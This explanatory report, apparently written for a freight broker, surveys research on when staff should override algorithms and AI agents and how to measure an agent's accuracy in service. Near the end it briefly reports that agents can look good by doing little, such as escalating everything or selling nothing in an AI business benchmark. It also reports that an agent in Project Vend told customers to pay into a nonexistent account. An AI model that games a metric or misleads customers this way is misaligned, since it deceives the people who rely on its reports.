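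*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two pricing experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Each week an algorithm forecasts demand for every product at 15 discount levels and sets a discount of up to 70% in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can replace it with a deeper discount, but their discount applies in every country. These overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

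The researchers ranked the overrides by the profit margin that Zalando's own software predicted for the manager's price compared with the algorithm's. To be cautious, they first tested only the lower-ranked half. For 15 days, the software blocked those overrides for randomly chosen groups of products, without the managers knowing. This first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries, lasted 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group.

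| Overrides blocked | Effect on profit from the affected products |
|---|---|
| Lower-ranked half, cautious experiment | +237% |
| All, larger experiment | −12.7%, not statistically significant |
| Lower-ranked half, larger experiment | +10.5%, not statistically significant |
| Higher-ranked half, larger experiment | −32.1% |

The 237% is so large partly because profit was low to begin with, and some of the products were losing money at the managers' prices. The last row, which matters more for anyone thinking of abolishing overrides, shows that blocking the managers' better decisions cost Zalando about a third of the profit on those products. Software the company already had could identify those decisions in advance.

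The software could recognise a good price but not set it because, according to Huelden and colleagues, Zalando limits how far the algorithm may move a price in a week, in case its forecast is wrong. A manager can exceed that limit, and if the forecast also supports the manager's price, two fairly independent sources support it. A freight reviewer who approves a rate above the agent's ceiling does much the same job.

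Three of the paper's four authors work at Zalando, and the profit figures cover only two weeks. Blocking discounts sharply reduced sales, and a dress that doesn't sell in July may need a bigger discount in September, so the figures may overstate how well the algorithm performed.

### What staff know and what they misread

Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a Chinese chain that gave some stores an ordering system and left others unchanged. The system recommended orders from a moving average of past sales, and store managers, who have their own kind of inside knowledge, could change its recommendations. Service levels, which measure how reliably a store has goods in stock when customers want them, rose by 2.9% without extra inventory. Managers spent 36.5% less time on ordering.

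Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended because they expected a rise in demand that the system hadn't yet detected. Chong's *Digitally-assisted empowerment* gives the example of a heatwave, when managers ordered more drinks. Shops in business districts also sell large amounts of certain snacks for corporate events. These are plausible reasons to overrule a moving average. But no store had the system with overrides disabled, so the study can't separate the benefit of the overrides from that of the recommendations.

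People can also confidently misread information on their own screen. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready-made meals at a European supermarket chain. Staff were more likely to cut the software's proposed order when the product had recently run out, probably because they treated sales as demand. If 20 customers want a lasagne and the shop has 12, the sales record shows 12. The software estimates the lost sales and proposes 20 for next time, which looks excessive to someone reading the record. When staff cut an order soon after a product had run out, the estimated chance that it would run out again was 37%, compared with 15% for cuts at other times.

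The study then simulated three rules for blocking cuts, using 842 cuts from two other stores in the chain. Of these, 154 had led to empty shelves.

| Rule | Cuts blocked | Empty shelves prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block small cuts | 549 | 111 | Extra stock costs more than the sales it saves |
| Block large cuts | 293 | 43 | Slightly profitable |
| Block cuts within a week of running out | 128 | 51 | Extra profit about four times the cost |

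The best rule targets one known error and leaves staff free to make other cuts, but 77 of the 128 cuts it blocked had done no harm. The paper suggests that a warning might be enough, which would let a clerk with a good reason go ahead. Neither blocking nor warning has been tested live in these stores.

A freight desk could adopt a rule like this once it knows its habitual errors. For example, clerks may cancel an agent's rebooking because the TMS shows a pickup, when the agent rebooked the shipment because the carrier had withdrawn that pickup record. The software could show clerks the carrier's correction before it accepts the cancellation.

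Pressure from other people is another source of bad overrides. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, found that managers improved on the forecasting model when historical data were limited or conditions uncertain, but did harm when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were misaligned. In freight, an account manager might ask a clerk to rebook a shipment because the customer has complained three times, even though the freight is already moving.

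The benefit is modest across a wider set of forecasts. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. This is consistent with the supermarket study, because lowering a forecast can be sensible in general but a mistake just after a product has run out.

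People may override the software in the wrong cases because they don't adjust for how much they know. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and co-authors. Participants tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful private information. If the software expects a truck at 2 p.m. and a clerk expects it at 4, a clerk who always splits the difference writes 3 p.m. That is too early if the driver has just rung to say 4, and too late if the clerk is only guessing.

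Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could see when they had information it had not used. The missed-pickup agent's screen could list the inputs to its decision as the dispatcher's answer and the carrier's tracking messages, and note that calls and emails to staff were not included. A clerk who has just heard from the shipper would then know that the agent had not used that information.

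The same overview describes a field experiment in which people worked with an algorithm to evaluate loan applications. They added more value when they treated contradictions in the algorithm's output as a reason to overrule it. A comparable contradiction in freight might be a 3 p.m. pickup time for a truck that reached the dock at 5 p.m. A contradiction like that is a better reason to override the agent than a vague sense that it is unreliable.

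### Correcting the system instead of the decision

If staff repeatedly overrule a system in the same way, the company can often change the system to make those overrides unnecessary. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, tried this in Alibaba's warehouses. Software there tells packers which box to use, which items to put in it and in what order. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

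Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons packers deviate from the software's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer finds a better solution using information the software lacks, such as that a coat folds smaller than its listed size. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or won't follow the instruction exactly. An arrangement that nearly fills a box on a computer may be too awkward to reproduce by hand, so the packer uses a larger box.

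Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages packers would switch to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested this for two weeks in 2018 with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time by 4.5%.

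Packers still switched boxes for nearly a quarter of those packages, so the model had captured only part of what bothered them. The experiment also compared two sets of instructions and didn't test taking away packers' freedom to ignore them, so it doesn't show that banning overrides would have been worse. Its main lesson is that a manager who saw only the 5.8% might have misdiagnosed the problem and told packers to obey, when some of the fault lay in instructions that were hard to carry out.

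Supermarket managers in an older study had better reasons for their changes. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) found that managers in five stores regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. They were correcting for the work of handling deliveries, which the ordering system left out. The system also didn't account for extra sales from better-stocked shelves. A method that learned from the managers' changes applied their correction more consistently than they did, and it spread the work more evenly with about the same amount of stock.

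Consistency can improve decisions more than private knowledge does. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, modelled each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices. In a field experiment, showing salespeople their own model's price increased profit, even though the model did not include what they knew about the customer that day.

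Staff can also correct an input and let the system decide again. Kesavan and Kushwaha tested this with Steele in a later experiment at a car parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025). Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, and profit was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. The experiment included 17,476 products but only 24 merchants, so the result depends heavily on the judgement of a few people.

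This gain of 4.92% and the earlier loss of 5.77% come from experiments with different tasks, so they are not enough to conclude that people should change inputs and never decisions. The idea is still attractive, because a merchant who has heard that a part is selling well knows something about demand but has no special skill at working out how many each store should hold.

The same division works for the missed-pickup agent. Suppose a clerk learns that a shipper's dock closes at noon today, and the agent has booked a truck for 2 p.m. The clerk could cancel the booking and arrange another, but it would be better to enter the closing time in the shipment record and have the agent replan the pickup, because every other agent that reads the record then gets the correction too. The clerk still needs a way to stop the truck if the new plan doesn't arrive in time.

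### When people and AI work on the same case

Laboratory studies give a broader but more artificial picture. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The analysis measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

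People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The second comparison is a demanding standard, since a company often doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its software will do better. But it is the right comparison for deciding whether to add a person to a system that could run without one.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. One experiment in the collection used the same procedure for different tasks.

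| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Overrides reduce errors only if they correct more decisions than they spoil. Given the hotel figures, if people overruled the AI on 20% of the reviews, it must have been right on about 60% of those, so they would have corrected about 8 reviews in every 100 and spoiled about 12.

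Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance. Only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those three had a better average result, but the gain was not statistically significant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the earlier analysis with 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier collection, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although they hadn't clearly helped in the earlier analysis.

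AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The shortfall of 0.35 is based on only the 171 of its 1,955 results that include the AI working alone. The findings about explanations and divided work are correlations, which could reflect other features of the experiments.

For freight, both analyses favour giving each case to one decision-maker over having a person second-guess all of the agent's work. The agent is right in about 97% of the 900 cases it handles alone, so people who overrule it there will probably do harm unless they have new information. It is right in 70% of unusual cases, and an experienced reviewer might well do better.

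### How far this applies to agents

The field experiments on prices, stock and packing involved forecasting or optimisation software, not language-model agents. *AutoAnalysis* covers language models, but in experiments where a person and the AI worked on a task together, not where a person supervised an agent that had already acted. The Taobao experiment is closer to supervision because workers could take over chats from an AI agent. However, it measured customers' ratings, and customers may give high ratings out of politeness even when the decision was wrong.

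Overrides of a freight agent could be more accurate than overrides of a forecast, because a clerk can check a 40-second recording to hear whether the dispatcher said four pallets or six, while a store manager has no way to look up tomorrow's demand. But automation bias may lead clerks to leave wrong actions alone, and looking for mistakes in calls that mostly went well is dull.

Agents also change more often. Suppose clerks overrule the agent about 20 times a day, whenever a dispatcher sounds unsure, and that either the agent or the clerk is right each time. If the agent is wrong in 60% of these cases, the clerks correct 12 decisions and spoil 8, which leaves four fewer mistakes a day. A new model then halves the agent's error rate in these cases to 30%. If the clerks keep overruling it as before, they correct 6 decisions and spoil 14, which adds eight mistakes a day, and they have no obvious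 way to notice. The broker therefore needs to remeasure the value of overrides after each model change.

### Which overrides to permit

The evidence supports letting staff override the system when they have information it lacks, and recording the reason for each override. The reasons let the broker distinguish valuable overrides from harmful ones, which an overall count would not. Suppose operators make 600 overrides in a month and choose one of four reasons from a list. Each override costs $4 in operator time, and each mistake costs $40.

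| Reason recorded | Overrides | Agent was right | Operator was right | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information from a call or email | 200 | 30 | 160 | $4,400 |
| Instruction hard to carry out | 100 | 55 | 40 | −$1,000 |
| Customer or colleague asked for it | 100 | 65 | 30 | −$1,800 |
| It looked wrong | 200 | 110 | 80 | −$2,000 |
| All | 600 | 260 | 310 | −$400 |

In the remaining 30 cases, both were wrong. A manager who looks only at the total might abolish overrides and lose $4,400 a month from the ones that work. The manager should keep those and ask whether the agent could receive the same calls and emails directly. Instructions that are hard to follow call for a redesign, as at Alibaba. Requests from customers or colleagues could go to a supervisor who doesn't answer to the account manager. When an action merely looks wrong, the software could ask the operator to play the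 relevant part of the call before changing anything.

The list of override reasons needs a space for the new fact and its source, such as "shipper phoned at 9:10, dock shut today". Otherwise operators will soon learn that "new information" is the reason that gets the fewest questions. Someone can also use the fact to update the shipment record or write a new rule. The override record should also keep the agent's original action so that someone can later compare it with the override.

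For missed pickups, that comparison is fairly easy because a terminal scan usually shows whether the freight had left. It is much harder for negotiated rates because nobody learns what the carrier would have accepted if the clerk had not changed the agent's offer. For rates, the broker could copy the car-parts chain and ignore a random share of overrides for a while. It should do this only when little money is at stake, and it should tell the operators beforehand, because people who find out later that the software discarded their decisions may stop making them.

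Overrides that stop a dangerous or irreversible action need a more generous rule. The formula assumes that wrongly stopping an action costs as much as wrongly allowing it, which isn't true when a clerk suspects that a driver at the gate is a thief. If a needless delay costs $100 and a stolen load $50,000, holding the freight saves money on average even if the clerk is right only one time in 400. Any operator should be able to stop such a release at once and record the reason afterwards.

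## What makes operators rely on the agent or work around it

A company that lets staff override a system can't be sure how often they will do it, or in which cases. In 2026, some Amazon warehouse managers overrode new staffing software so often that planners wanted to remove the option, while some of Amazon's office staff were using AI tools that they said produced bad work. Whether operators rely on a system depends partly on what they know about the case, but also on their workload and the blame they expect.

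### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the agent will do the job properly when something is at stake. Reliance is what the operator does, such as letting a rebooking stand without listening to the call recording. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier research, separates the two. An operator's trust and reliance often don't match. A clerk with ninety calls to check may rely on an agent they distrust, and a clerk who trusts the agent may still overrule it to satisfy an angry customer.

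Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, did both. They asked people to rate their confidence in a statistical model from 1 to 5, and had them choose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. For numerical advice, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

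**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

A clerk who always splits the difference with the software gives its advice a weight of 0.5.

An overall approval rate isn't enough. Suppose two reviewers each approve the agent's proposals in 70 of the 100 unusual cases, and that rejecting a correct proposal leads to a wrong action.

| Reviewer | Right proposals approved | Wrong proposals rejected | Wrong actions that result |
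|---|---|---|---|
| Approves exactly the right ones | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| Approves seven in ten at random | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 42 |

The second reviewer does more harm than having no reviewer, which would leave 30 wrong actions. The broker should therefore aim for operators to rely on the agent according to how accurate it is in each kind of case. Operators should mostly leave routine pickup records alone and question proposals about partial loads.

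Operators' own experience can mislead them about how reliable the agent is. Reviewers mainly see escalated cases, in which the agent's proposal is wrong 30% of the time. In the 900 cases it handles alone, it is wrong 3.3% of the time. A reviewer who judges the agent by the escalated cases will overestimate its error rate on those 900 by a factor of about nine. The broker can correct this by showing operators the agent's measured accuracy for each kind of case.

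### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing software forecasts package volumes in a warehouse, recalculates about every three minutes how many people each role needs, and recommends moving workers between roles. Business Insider reported on it on 18 June 2026, using internal planning documents, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon said those numbers were inaccurate and came from hypothetical models, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

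Business Insider reported in July, drawing on additional documents and Slack messages, that some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls. According to *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, one manager asked for an immediate shutdown soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend enforcement.

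Many of the managers' reasons concerned the software's decisions. They said it overreacted to short dips in package volume, took people away from urgent work, and stopped managers from reassigning idle staff. One said the staffing changes made packages circulate around the building instead of going through the first time. Another asked whether the software knew that a tall, heavy worker called Henry was much better at chasing up late work than Henrietta, who was 67 and under five feet tall.

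Other reasons had more to do with the managers' own results. Some wanted to keep extra people in their area to protect its productivity. This can be hard to distinguish from a well-founded objection, since a manager who keeps two spare packers may be hoarding staff or may know that a late truck is about to arrive.

The internal documents also described managers who overstaffed, exploited loopholes, or edited time records to hide hours. Hidden hours could distort the software's staffing recommendations as well as the budget. If twelve people pack 1,200 parcels an hour but the records show only ten, the software calculates 120 parcels per person instead of 100. The next time 1,200 parcels must be packed in an hour, it recommends ten packers. They can pack only 1,000, so the manager has good reason to hide two people again.

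### Whether enforcement gives a fairer test

Amazon's planners concluded that managers' changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. One planning document, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), stated, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." The planners also argued that they couldn't properly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement.

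If the software sends six packers to the loading dock and a manager brings four back, nobody learns how the shift would have gone with all six there. Managers presumably leave alone the moves they agree with, so the moves that take effect aren't a representative sample of the software's decisions.

A fair test can enforce the software's decisions in only some cases, though. At Zalando, Huelden and colleagues blocked managers' price changes only for randomly chosen groups of products. Amazon could likewise enforce the software's staffing plan on randomly chosen shifts and compare packages shipped per hour of labour on those shifts with the rate on other shifts. If it enforced the plan on every shift, it could compare the results only with past ones.

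One of the planners' measures of success for 2026 was a fall in manual changes by managers. That is a poor measure of the algorithm, because managers make fewer changes both when it improves and when they give up correcting it.

Amazon told Business Insider that the report's central premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, and that managers were still responsible for staffing decisions. According to IT之家, a spokesperson said the Slack channel existed to collect feedback and contained only a few managers, whose comments didn't represent the current technology. Amazon also said that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document. The messages are good evidence of what some managers objected to, but not of how often managers across Amazon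 overrode the software or how well it works now.

### AutoFlow in 2019

From about 2014, Amazon engineers watched warehouse staff plan shifts in spreadsheets and turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another. In spring 2019, executives told managers at a large warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which it refreshed every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but they were mostly supposed to leave it alone.

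Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department there, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2021 that the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" and learn from the crash. He thought his team could do better than the software and found the instruction hard to accept. At first the software overreacted to small shifts in demand, moving people to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the software improved over time but gives no figures, so the harm done in the bad months and the size of the later gain are unknown.

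Executives had said they expected failures, so a manager who followed a bad recommendation could reasonably blame the 2019 instruction. Mistakes also did fairly little harm, since a worker at the wrong station wastes a couple of hours. A broker shouldn't copy this approach for carrier selection, where an early failure might be a stolen load.

Managers complained about overreaction in 2026 much as they had in 2019, although the newer software recalculates five times as often. So managers who had watched AutoFlow improve still had reason to doubt its successor.

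### After people see a mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues tested how seeing an algorithm make mistakes affects people's willingness to use it. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well real MBA students had done, using information such as test scores and work experience. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the results. A second saw a statistical model's forecasts and results, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within 5 percentile points of the student's actual result.

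In five experiments with 2,367 participants in total, a model was more accurate than people every time. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat a person. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

An agent that is 94% accurate has a 71% chance of making at least one mistake in any 20 cases, so any operator will soon see one. Hiding mistakes would be a bad remedy, because operators who never see one have little reason to check. Publishing a table in which the agent outperforms the clerks may not be enough to persuade operators either, since many people abandoned a model even after seeing it perform better. But freight operators don't have to make one choice for the next ten cases, so they can keep relying on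 the agent for plain answers and stop relying on it for partial loads.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, so people don't distrust algorithms in general. They point out that the 2015 paper, which others have cited as evidence of how often people use algorithms, is about the effect of seeing one err. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than other people did, which made them less accurate. New clerks may therefore accept too many of the agent's proposals, and experienced dispatchers too few.

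### Giving operators some say

A small amount of control can make people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report three studies with paid forecasting tasks. People chose an imperfect algorithm considerably more often when they could change its forecasts. Those who could move a forecast by only 2 percentile points chose the algorithm about as often as those who could move it by 10.

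Letting clerks adjust software forecasts can reduce the overall error even if their changes make the forecasts worse, because more clerks may then use the software. Suppose software predicts truck arrivals with an average error of 10 minutes, and clerks working alone are off by 20. If half of the clerks use the software, the average error is 15 minutes. If letting them make small adjustments raises the software's error to 12 minutes but leads three-quarters of them to use it, the average error falls to 14 minutes.

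Kohei Kawaguchi, an economist, tested an algorithm at a company that runs drinks machines around Tokyo. Each week, it recommended which products each machine should stock, then used the sales data to update its estimates. The algorithm increased revenue in simulations but not in the field experiment, because workers on average didn't follow its advice, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but they said the main obstacle was the extra work (HKUST, 2022). Workers may therefore ignore advice they believe if following it means carrying different drinks to a machine every week.

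Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. If a worker expected an iced tea to sell 40 bottles a week, the algorithm would start near 40 and adjust its estimate as real sales came in. Workers followed this version slightly more often. The best performers had been more likely than others to ignore the original advice, but they were more likely to follow the advice that included their forecasts.

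Taking part may have made workers feel responsible for the result. It may also have made the algorithm recommend what they would have done anyway. The difference matters to a company because agreement is of little use if the algorithm merely repeats the workers' mistakes.

A broker could combine both ideas by asking clerks which carriers usually send late confirmations, using their answers to set the agent's first estimates, and letting clerks move a rebooked pickup by up to an hour without giving a reason. These measures would probably increase reliance on a bad agent as readily as on a good one, so the broker should use them only for kinds of cases where it has already measured the agent's accuracy.

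### Too many false alarms

An escalation works like an alarm, alerting a reviewer that something may be wrong. False alarms can lead people to ignore true ones. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Bliss and colleagues, people did a demanding task while responding to alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine, a pattern called probability matching.

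If freight reviewers did the same with the 100 unusual cases, they would look closely at about 30 and approve the rest. They would not know which 30 to pick, so they would find about 9 of the 30 mistakes.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared warning systems that gave false alarms with ones that missed real faults. Misses made people less willing to assume that all was well when the system was silent. False alarms did too, and also weakened people's response when an alarm sounded. An agent that escalates too much could therefore lead operators to neglect the cases it escalates and waste time second-guessing the ones it handles alone.

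Evidence from real work is more reassuring. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at US air traffic control centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but they showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. A controller can see both aircraft on the radar display and judge the danger independently. A freight reviewer can do the same only if the handover message makes the evidence easy to check.

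Even under good escalation rules, the agent will often be right about the cases it escalates. With a 90% threshold, it should escalate a case that it correctly rates as 85% safe, although its proposals in such cases would be right 85 times in 100. Reviewers need to know this, or they will take a correct escalation as a sign that the agent escalates too often. The broker should also limit needless escalations for the reviewers' sake. If reviewers received the harder cases as well as the unusual ones, the share of wrong proposals in their queue would fall from 30% to about 15%.

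### Blame

Amazon says that managers are still responsible for staffing, but its planners wanted them to overrule the software less often. A manager in that position can expect blame both for following a bad recommendation and for rejecting a good one, and the balance between the two affects when people override the software.

Suppose an operator thinks the agent is wrong with probability u, and that if the agent is wrong the operator is right. Let b be the blame for a mistaken override and c the blame for letting a wrong action stand. An operator who wants to avoid blame will override when u × c is greater than (1 − u) × b, which gives:

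**u > b / (b + c)**

If operators are blamed equally for a mistaken override and for letting the agent's mistake through, they override when the agent is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, they wait until they are 80% sure the agent is wrong, and if letting a mistake through brings four times as much, they override once they see a 20% chance that it is wrong. In the freight example, the broker benefits from an override when the agent is more than 55% likely to be wrong, so roughly equal blame works best.

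Unequal blame can also come from outsiders' attitudes. In 2013 research by Shaffer and co-authors, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A clerk may cancel a sound rebooking partly because "I checked it myself" is a better answer to an angry customer than "the agent said so". Supervisors can reduce this pressure by judging an override on the facts the clerk had at the time rather than its outcome.

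### When people have to comply

Accounts from people whose work is closely measured suggest how workers comply with a system they don't trust. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of how workers in Amazon's warehouses respond to labour tracking, imposed productivity rates and managers' interventions. It analyses some of these responses as "work games", the tricks people use to keep some control over their work. The managers who edited time records in 2026 seem to have been responding in a similar way.

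Brown (2021), an Amazon worker, testified to the US Senate that systems monitored staff every second as they scanned items, and that pausing to wipe sweat away could lead to a write-up. A report by the Senate HELP Committee says Amazon requires low-level managers to audit workers and disciplines people for moving too slowly. A worker in Nevada told Bloomberg Businessweek that colleagues overloaded shelves until they were in danger of collapsing, and that people had to do unsafe things to reach their numbers. Amazon said it was changing its productivity tracking to make employees' problems easier to spot. These accounts come from current or former staff and a critical inquiry, so they can't show how common such experiences are.

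A high compliance rate can mislead because it can include cases where operators follow the agent's mistakes. If a worker followed the agent's instruction to overload a shelf, the warehouse's system would record it as fast work. A freight clerk whose bonus depends on accepting the agent's bookings might similarly let a truck go to a closed dock and say nothing.

*Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) describes a software developer at Amazon whose job is now mostly to fix what AI breaks. Amazon expects her to use its coding tool, Kiro, which she says often produces flawed code that she has to correct or discard. A count of her sessions with the tool would suggest that she relies on it heavily, but it would not include the repairs. Operators who gain nothing from a system have little reason to learn when to trust it. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Section, 40%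 of rank-and-file employees said AI saved them no time, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

Relying too much on AI has also caused problems at Amazon. Its retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links them to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. The company then gave people a larger role in checking. The advice apparently looked sound enough to act on, whereas the warehouse managers were rejecting recommendations that may often have been right. A general campaign to raise or lower trust in AI would have made one of these problems worse.

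### Advice, reasons or enforcement

A company can offer the system's output as advice, apply it unless an operator gives a reason to override it, or enforce it. The choice also affects how much the company can learn.

| Policy | Trust | Errors | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | People can stop using it after a bad week, so it has to earn their trust | Staff can stop its mistakes but may also ignore good advice | Weak, because nobody sees what the ignored advice would have achieved |
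| Override with a reason | Operators keep some control and have to explain themselves | Depends on whether they override when they have new information | Better, if they give honest reasons and someone acts on them |
| Enforcement | People may comply without trusting it, or look for loopholes | Prevents good overrides as well as bad ones, and a fault can reach every site | Clear results only with honest records and a comparison group |

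An advisory role suits a new system whose accuracy nobody has measured, as long as following its advice takes little extra work. In the vending-machine experiment, advice alone did not deliver the algorithm's potential benefit. Giving only advice also leaves operators few chances to see the system succeed, since they mostly watch it handle cases where they already agreed with it.

For most freight work, requiring a reason for each override is the better default. It makes overrides slightly harder without preventing them, and the reasons can reveal missing information, such as a dock's closing time. Giving a reason should take seconds. If the form takes five minutes, or supervisors rank clerks by how seldom they override, clerks will let doubtful bookings stand, and the override rate will fall without the bookings getting any better.

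Enforcement makes sense for hard rules, such as a ban on unsafe carriers, and for decisions where a controlled test has shown that people make results worse. Even then, operators need a way to stop an action that is about to cause serious harm. If the company tests enforcement on randomly chosen shifts, it should leave those shifts out of managers' performance figures, so managers have less reason to hide packers from the software.

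## Checking the agent in service and changing its limits

Whether a broker enforces the agent's decisions or lets operators override them, it needs to know how accurate the agent is in each kind of case. Measurements made before launch go out of date as carriers, customers and models change, so the broker has to keep measuring while the agent works. It should also decide in advance which results would widen or reduce the agent's authority.

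### Why the automation rate misleads

Suppose two agents each have a 90% automation rate, completing 900 of 1,000 daily cases and escalating the other 100. One makes 10 silent errors a day and the other makes 60. At $40 per error, those errors cost $400 and $2,400 a day. An automation rate, such as the 95% that C.H. Robinson reports for missed pickups, doesn't measure this difference.

Even equally accurate agents can differ this way. The example agent's 60 daily mistakes fall to 30 if it escalates the 100 unusual cases, to about 54 if it escalates 100 cases at random, and to 58 if it escalates 100 routine ones.

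Five other measures are more informative. The values below apply if the agent escalates the unusual cases and reviewers get 5% of them wrong.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | Wrong actions as a share of the cases the agent completed alone | 30 of 900, or 3.3% |
| Needless escalations | Escalated cases of a kind where letting the agent act would have cost less on average | None |
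| Catch rate | Wrong proposals that reviewers reject, as a share of all the wrong proposals they see | 27 of 30, or 90% |
| Time to resolution | Time from the missing confirmation to evidence that the freight is moving | 20 minutes for 96 escalated cases, 20 hours for 4 |
| Cost per case | Staff, errors, audits, phone and model charges, divided by all cases | $2.20 before phone and model charges |

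An escalation isn't needless just because the agent's proposal was right, so the broker has to count needless escalations by group, such as all the cases from one trigger.

The average time to resolution in the table is 67 minutes, which does not match any of the 100 cases. Reporting the share of cases that missed a cut-off is more useful. The cost per case includes $600 for two reviewers' pay, $200 for their mistakes, $1,200 for silent errors and $200 for auditing 50 cases.

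The broker needs all five measures because an agent can do well on one by doing little work. For example, an agent that escalates everything makes no silent errors. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows a similar effect in a contest between small online businesses run by AI models. By early December 2026, all 15 businesses had lost money. The five run by OpenAI's models had the smallest average loss, $89, but had sold nothing. The five run by Anthropic's models had lost $203 on average and made 11 sales.

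### A shop and a café run by agents

A trial by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, shows what such measures can reveal. In *Project Vend*, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers over Slack. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it also told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist.

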